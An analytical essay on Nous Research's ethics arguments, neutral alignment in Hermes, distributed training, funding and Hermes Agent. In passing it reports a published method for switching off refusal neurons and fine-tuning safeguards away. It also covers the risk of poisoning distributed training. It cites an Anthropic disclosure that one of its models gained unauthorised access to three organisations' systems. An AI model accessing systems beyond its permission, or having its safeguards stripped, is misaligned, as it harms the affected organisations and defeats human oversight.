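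### The "Glass House" essay

Nous Research had made its own case in 2024 in an unsigned essay, *Open Source AI Ethics*, which appears in the *Nous Blog* index as "From Black Box to Glass House". The essay mentions a news report from July and treats the American presidential election as undecided, so Nous wrote it between July and November. Its tone is milder than Quesnelle's. Nous accepted that closed companies have a right to exist, thanked them for their contributions, and asked only that open developers receive the same consideration.

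Its main argument was that a policy of keeping models secret will fail because secrets leak. Nous listed a hack of OpenAI's internal messages, a data leak at Anthropic, and the leak of Mistral's model Miqu, and added that American federal agencies had reported 32,000 cybersecurity breaches in 2023. This is good evidence that companies and governments are bad at security, but only one of the three AI examples, Miqu, involved a model's weights. A release also gives a model to everyone at once, whereas a theft may give it to only one government or gang. If leaks are a real danger, better security is at least as natural a response as publication.

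Nous also argued that open software is safer because more people can inspect it. It cited Linux, saying that its community fixes vulnerabilities more than 50% faster than closed competitors do. Inspecting a language model is different, because no one can find the cause of dangerous advice by reading its weights the way a programmer can read Linux's code. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model without asking permission, which is valuable for safety research.

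Nous can partly answer this objection because it has published data as well as weights. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a fine-tuning dataset of about 390 million tokens, which anyone can now download and read. But Nous built Hermes 3 on Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 40,000 times as many, and Meta has not published that data.

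The belief that openness helps defenders has since won some support in the industry. According to Artifacts' *Open it up*, several industry leaders launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in 2026 to develop open AI technology for defence, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face's systems. Closed developers do not have perfect control of their models either. Artifacts also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

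Nous warned that requiring licences for AI would concentrate power. It asked left-leaning readers how they would feel if Donald Trump controlled the licensing, and right-leaning readers how they would feel if Kamala Harris did. This is a fair objection to a system in which politicians decide what a model may say, but it is weaker against a rule that requires safety tests for the largest training runs, since such a rule would not affect hobbyists. Nous also argued that it was too early to regulate open-source AI because the Open Source Initiative had not finished defining it. That reason stopped applying soon afterwards, when the Initiative published version 1.0 of its definition in October 2024.

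Nous ended the essay by addressing misuse. It pointed out that anyone can already find dangerous information in books or through a search engine, and compared the risk that language models will create bioterrorists to the chance that celebrity cookbooks will create great chefs. The comparison is limited because a language model, unlike a cookbook, can answer questions and work out why an attempt failed, and software like Hermes Agent can also carry out some of the steps.

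The evidence on this point is incomplete. In the 2026 talk *The open weight dilemma*, the speaker replied to people who consider the risk speculative by citing OCCULT, a framework for measuring how much language models could help with cyberattacks. Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, published it in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice tests on attack techniques and had some act as attackers in a simulated network. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was the first to answer over 90% of the questions in one set correctly.

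This shows that a model anyone can download contains a great deal of information about hacking, but not that it gives an attacker much that a search engine would not, which is the claim Nous denied. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare attackers who have the model with similar attackers who have only the internet. The result is also old, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than DeepSeek-R1.

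### Neutral alignment

The company put its views on misuse into practice in Hermes. It calls this approach neutral alignment, which means that the user sets the model's values and manner, mainly through the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation begins. When the prompt tells Hermes 3 to speak like Shakespeare, it answers a question about the number of letters in a word in Shakespearean prose, and a model trained this way should also refuse all medical questions if told to. With no system prompt, the largest version did not always behave like an assistant. Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier* describes how it played a frightened person with no memory when the company's staff asked it who it was.

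To get this behaviour, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang chose training examples that encouraged the model to follow its prompts "exactly and neutrally", and removed examples in which a model refused. They argued that a language model can do very little by itself, and that people give it power over the outside world when they build it into a larger system. They therefore thought the guardrails belonged in that system. They also believed that restrictions inside the model cut off whole lines of thought, and wrote that for Hermes there is "no such thing as latent thoughtcrime".

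Nous followed this principle by putting guardrails on its own chatbot, as VentureBeat reported in *Unrestricted AI group Nous Research launches first chatbot with guardrails*. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The argument was also easier to accept in 2024, when Hermes mostly produced text. Nous has since built Hermes Agent, which lets models take actions, and because it is open source, users can change any safeguards it contains.

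In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on refusals by writing 166 prompts of kinds that leading models tend to refuse and having another model judge the answers. The largest Hermes 4 scored about 57% in its reasoning mode, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 17%. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, but in three categories, including harm to children and self-harm, the team reversed the scoring and rewarded refusals. These exceptions are sensible, but Nous made them rather than leaving the choice to users, so even Nous did not want a completely neutral model.

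It is also unclear who the user is. In TWiT's summary of a podcast appearance, Quesnelle says the end user decides the model's values. But when a business builds a product on Hermes, the business writes the system prompt, and its customers may never see it. Neutral alignment then shifts control from the model's developer to the business. Third parties, such as someone defrauded with text the model helped write, also have no say.

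Defenders of Nous can reply that refusals in an open-weight model protect very little. Anyone with modest skills can remove them by fine-tuning, and Nous Research has published a method that finds the neurons behind refusals and switches them off. This is a strong reply, but other safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

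They could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Only the developer of the base model can use the method. Nous starts from models by Meta and Alibaba, so for most of its releases another company has already determined what information the base model learned.

In November 2026 Nous moved further from neutrality. Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B additional training to "reinforce Western values" and tested the result with 803 prompts in seven categories. According to EconoTimes' *Nous Research Reports Arete-27B Propaganda Measure at 1% After Training* (2026), the company's measure of propaganda in the answers fell from 22% to 1%. Nous designed both the model and the test, but it published them along with the training data, so others can check the figure.

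Nous justified choosing Arete's values by arguing that the leading laboratories share a similar worldview, so agents built on their models could make the same mistakes at the same time. A wider choice of models with different values would reduce that risk, and anyone who dislikes Arete's values can retrain it. But this is an argument for variety among developers, whereas neutral alignment was supposed to let users choose the values, and Nous chose Arete's before users could.

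## Venture funding and Nous Research's place among open-weight developers

Nous could make Arete only because Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. Quesnelle had worried about this kind of reliance for years, at first with Meta as the supplier. *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discusses the problem. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Quesnelle asked. He said closed developers would keep improving while open ones would be stuck. Nous could not train a Llama 4 in the ordinary way because it did not have 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time. Its large community might lend their GPUs, but only the internet connected them.

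In *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, Quesnelle said the worry dated from before Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and that the technical work took about a year. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about Nous's preliminary report on 27 August 2024, so the work had probably begun by the autumn of 2023, within months of Quesnelle joining.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and published the weights of two versions, Scout and Maverick. A year later it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a closed model. Meta may have since resumed publishing some weights, since Nous Research included a "Muse Glimmer 30B" among the models it compared with Arete in November 2026. Quesnelle was right that Meta could change its mind, but he was too pessimistic when he called releasing base models almost economically unsound. Alibaba, DeepSeek,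 Mistral, Google and Nvidia all publish weights and have commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more people run models.

### Training over the internet

When many GPUs train one model, each processes different text and calculates a gradient, which contains one number for each parameter and is used to update the model. The GPUs then share their gradients to keep all copies of the model identical. For a model with 15 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 30 gigabytes at every step. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 40 minutes.

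DisTrO and its forerunner, DeMo, send only a small part of the gradient data. Each GPU adds its new gradient to a running total and applies the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images and rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The GPU sends the few waves with the largest amplitudes, removes them from its total and keeps the rest, which can grow until they are large enough to send. The other GPUs reverse the transform to recover a change to the parameters. Quesnelle put the reduction at about a thousand to one, which would cut the 40 minutes to 2.4 seconds.

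Peng, who had worked in signal processing, had the original idea for DeMo. He and Quesnelle developed it with Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team and co-inventor of Adam, the most popular method for turning gradients into parameter changes. Quesnelle admitted that nobody knows what a frequency in a gradient corresponds to. As with YaRN, the evidence for DeMo is that it works in experiments.

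DisTrO reduces traffic but not the memory each participant needs, because each must still hold the whole model. Quesnelle said that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on a single eight-GPU server. By the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter, even a 15-billion-parameter model needs about 240 gigabytes, ten times what a 4090 holds. Large companies can also use DisTrO. Quesnelle agreed with his interviewer that a company could use it to link two data centres, so the technique does not necessarily help outsiders catch up.

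In December 2024 Nous trained a 15-billion-parameter model across distant data centres and showed the progress live on its website. It reported that the loss fell at least as fast as in conventional training. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe Cloud, Northern Data and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the GPUs. The run was good evidence that data centres can train a model together at a distance, but because the suppliers were professionals with good equipment, it did not test whether a crowd of strangers could do the same.

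### Why Psyche uses a blockchain

Psyche, the network Nous built around DisTrO, runs on the Solana blockchain because it relies on strangers' computers. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without any one of them controlling it. Malhotra gave Schwartz two reasons for using one. First, people would contribute more idle computing power if they were paid, and cryptocurrency already offered a payment system open to anybody. Second, a dishonest participant might send back bad data to spoil the model, and blockchains can keep working when some of their members are faulty. Quesnelle similarly explained that without a central server, the machines need another way to agree on who does what.

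The argument about payment is the stronger one. A blockchain can get participants to agree on which updates they received, but it cannot show whether an update came from honest training. Somebody still has to use GPU time to check, perhaps by repeating part of the calculation. Schwartz noted doubts about whether Nous could prevent dishonest updates from poisoning the model and still match the efficiency of one data centre. Nous planned to admit only participants with access to data centres at first. It could have paid a few known companies by bank transfer, so the case for a blockchain depends on a later and much more open version of Psyche.

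Malhotra acknowledged that many AI researchers distrust cryptocurrency because it leaves "a lot of room for grift", and he worried about how it would affect a serious laboratory. But according to the Chinese news report *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), Quesnelle already had experience in the industry as principal engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company. The early cryptocurrency investors would have had their own reasons to like the idea, although neither cofounder mentioned this.

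Nous started its most ambitious run on Psyche in May 2025. The model, Consilience, was to have 40 billion parameters and learn from 20 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing a training run needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of tokens. That gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Consilience. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Nous was therefore planning a base model on a serious scale. But the Nous Research index of posts has no entry for a finished Consilience, and the company's main releases since then have started from other developers' models.

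### From token valuation to company valuation

Nous had raised about $20 million in seed funding by early 2025, including the $5.2 million raised in January 2024. Schwartz named Distributed Global, North Island Ventures and Delphi Ventures among the investors. In April 2025 he reported a $50 million Series A, the first large round after the seed stage. Nearly all of it came from Paradigm, a venture firm specialising in cryptocurrency, and much of it was for computing power.

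An anonymous source told Schwartz that the round gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. A token valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens the company plans to issue, just as an ordinary valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company plans to issue a billion tokens and an investor agrees to pay a dollar per token, the token valuation is $1 billion, even if no token exists yet. Unlike shares, tokens don't necessarily give their holders part of the company. They carry only what the issuer attaches to them, which on a training network might just be a means of paying for GPU time. At a $1 billion token valuation, $50 million would buy 5% of the tokens and possibly no equity.

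Schwartz did not report how Paradigm's investment was divided between shares and tokens. Nous had not decided whether to create its own token or pay participants in Solana's token. 茄子 still treats the $1 billion as the value of the company, which would make Nous a unicorn, a private start-up worth at least that much. The Block says the figure was for a token that had yet to launch, but describes the next valuation, $1.5 billion, as a sharp step up. The two numbers measure different things, so they do not show that the company's value rose by half.

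The $1.5 billion valuation first appeared in July 2026, when TechCrunch reported that Nous was finalising a round of at least $75 million led by Robot Ventures, with Union Square Ventures taking part. Dina reported on 7 October that the round had closed at $90 million, bringing Nous's total funding to about $160 million. Robot Ventures and Union Square Ventures both invested, along with Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung, Y Combinator and Menlo Ventures. The Wall Street Journal reported the same valuation, but Nous did not confirm it.

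Rolnick, the chief executive, called $90 million "modest in modern fundraising", which was fair given that Instinct, a rival agent company, raised $1 billion the same year. Much of the Series A was for computing power, whereas the new round is for Hermes for Businesses, a version of the company's agent that lets firms choose models by price and keep their use of AI private. The investors Dina names are mostly general technology firms, and they seem to be betting more on business software than on a decentralised training network.

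### What Nous sells

By March 2025 Nous Research had already begun to move towards selling services by announcing Nous Portal, which charges developers to run models on the company's servers, as Malhotra had described a year before. People could still download Hermes for free, but many would rather pay than find the hardware to run it, since the largest Hermes 3 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes.

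Hermes 4 followed in August 2025 and could write out its reasoning before answering when the user asked. Hermes 4.3 came out that December and could handle up to 512,000 tokens at once, 250 times the limit that had frustrated Quesnelle in 2023. Nous fine-tuned it over Psyche, so the network had at last produced a finished model, although one that began from another company's weights.

NousCoder-14B, released in January 2026, shows what a small laboratory can add to such weights. Nous trained it with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems. Software ran each of the model's solutions against test cases, and training made the successful ones more likely, so no stronger model had to supply the answers. According to Distill Intelligence's *Nous Research introduces Token Superposition Training for efficient LLM pretraining*, the model scored 67.87% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition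 problems, counting only the first attempt at each. That is 7.08 points above the roughly 61% scored by Qwen3-14B, the Alibaba model Nous started from.

Hermes Agent made Nous much better known than any of these models had. Nous released it in February 2026, weeks after a similar program, OpenClaw, went viral. The user sends a request from a computer or through an app such as Telegram, and the software passes it to a language model with notes from earlier work and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a web search or a command to run, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the job is done. The agent can then save the procedure as a "skill", a text file that it loads for similar jobs later. The launch version had more than 40 built-in skills, according to Nous Research.

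Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Lives In The Cloud* advertises plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month with access to more than 200 models. Nous can therefore earn money from the agent no matter who made the underlying model, which protects the business if a supplier stops publishing weights.

The adoption figures are large but hard to interpret:

- On 9 May 2026 the agent used 271 billion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. 茄子 reports that this put it first, ahead of OpenClaw.
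- By July it had about 214,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and nearly 40,000 forks, or copies that developers can modify.
- By October people had cloned it more than 24 million times, according to Nous. The Wall Street Journal gave over 22 million downloads.
- Nous estimated that it accounted for about 2.5% of all the tokens that language models process worldwide.

The OpenRouter figure is the best evidence of real use, because somebody had to supply or pay for those tokens, but it covers only one day on one service. A clone is a download of the code, and one person or automated system can make hundreds, so 24 million clones could come from far fewer users. The 2.5% share is an internal estimate, and nobody publishes the total.

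Nous has also used the agent to shorten the agent's own code. According to the company's blog index, 1,393 copies working over about nineteen hours cut the Python code, excluding tests, by 34.4%. Nous paid about $19,300 for the models and estimated that people would have cost between $150,000 and $1.8 million. The wide range suggests a rough guess, and shorter code is not always better, but even the low estimate is nearly eight times what Nous paid.

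By December 2026 Nous Research was hiring people to install Hermes Enterprise at customers' sites and to build a mobile app. It was also still researching base models. Earlier that year it had published Token Superposition Training, which groups tokens together at the start of training and makes the process two to three times faster for the same amount of computation.

### Whose models are underneath

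The main Hermes releases have used base models from at least five companies.

| Release | Date | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | June 2023 | LLaMA 13B | Meta |
| Hermes, Llama 2 version | July 2023 | Llama 2 13B | Meta |
| Hermes 2 | From late 2023 | Mainly Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Yi-34B | Mistral; 01.AI |
| Hermes 3 | August 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| Hermes 4, 70B and 405B | August 2025 | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
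| Hermes 4, 14B | August 2025 | Qwen3-14B | Alibaba |
| Hermes 4.3 | December 2025 | Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance |

Nous based the two largest versions of Hermes 4 on the older Llama 3.1, although Llama 4 had been available for four months. Quesnelle had feared having to do without Llama 4, but it turned out not to matter much to Nous. Many developers had found it disappointing, and by then they had alternatives.

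DeepSeek trains base models from scratch, which Nous has mostly left to others. It estimated the cost of renting GPUs for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Nous could have paid that from its Series A, so money alone doesn't explain why it still fine-tunes other people's models. To train a similar model, Nous would also have needed DeepSeek's engineers and the results of those earlier experiments. And a new base model is useful only if it's better than the ones developers can download for free.

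DeepSeek published V3's weights and a detailed technical report but did not release the training data. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle founded by the Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, publishes its training data too. For Olmo 3, a model family from November 2025, it released the training text, the code, the final weights and copies of the model from different stages of training. Researchers can search the text to find out whether a model was trained on a particular test question, which they can't do for the Llama models on which Hermes 3 is built.

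Nous is comparatively open about the part it does itself. It released NousCoder's weights, training problems and logs, and was just as open with Arete. Hermes Agent is open source by any ordinary definition, since the MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the code. The models do not meet version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Nous cannot supply what Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance have withheld. Llama 3.1's licence also forbids some uses. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for the Hermes models, though Nous usually says "open source".

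### An American laboratory on Chinese bases

On its website Nous Research calls itself "a leader in the American open source AI movement". The company is American, as were Meta's base models, but Hermes 4.3, NousCoder and Arete all started from Chinese base models, a practice that goes back to the Yi version of Hermes 2 in 2023. The claim fairly describes where the company is and who works on its software, but is misleading if taken to mean that the models are American from the start.

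When it released Arete, Nous wrote that Chinese open-weight models were among the strongest available and thanked Alibaba for the "raw materials". It chose Qwen3.8-27B as the best-performing model that people could run on their own machines, then trained it by distillation from a stronger model, as it had the first Hermes. PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026) identifies the stronger model as Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Using Inkling avoided the earlier problem with OpenAI's terms.

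The additional training ran twice through about 26 million tokens. Propaganda fell, and the average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. All the training and test prompts were in English, so the improvement may not carry over to questions in Chinese. Nous also cited studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the work appeared to be for an American organisation. It did not claim to have fixed every such behaviour, and a test of political answers would not show whether it had.

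Nous's own results also weaken the case for starting from Qwen if political reliability is the main concern. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about the same size, repeated propaganda in 0.5% of its answers without extra training by Nous, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% for Arete. Muse Glimmer also scored 0.5% and was about as accurate as Arete on the facts. A customer would have a reason to prefer Arete only if they wanted Qwen's other abilities.

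By late 2026, American developers could choose from strong open-weight models made in several countries. Besides Gemma, Nous tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the French Mistral Large 4 and China's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Inkling scored highest on facts, with 3.96, and Mistral was second with 3.65. The questions covered politically sensitive topics about China, so the scores are little guide to ability in coding or mathematics, where Chinese models are much more competitive. The best closed models were still some months ahead. If Nous wanted an American base model, it could now use Nemotron from Nvidia, one of its investors, but it would still rely on another company to publish the next one.
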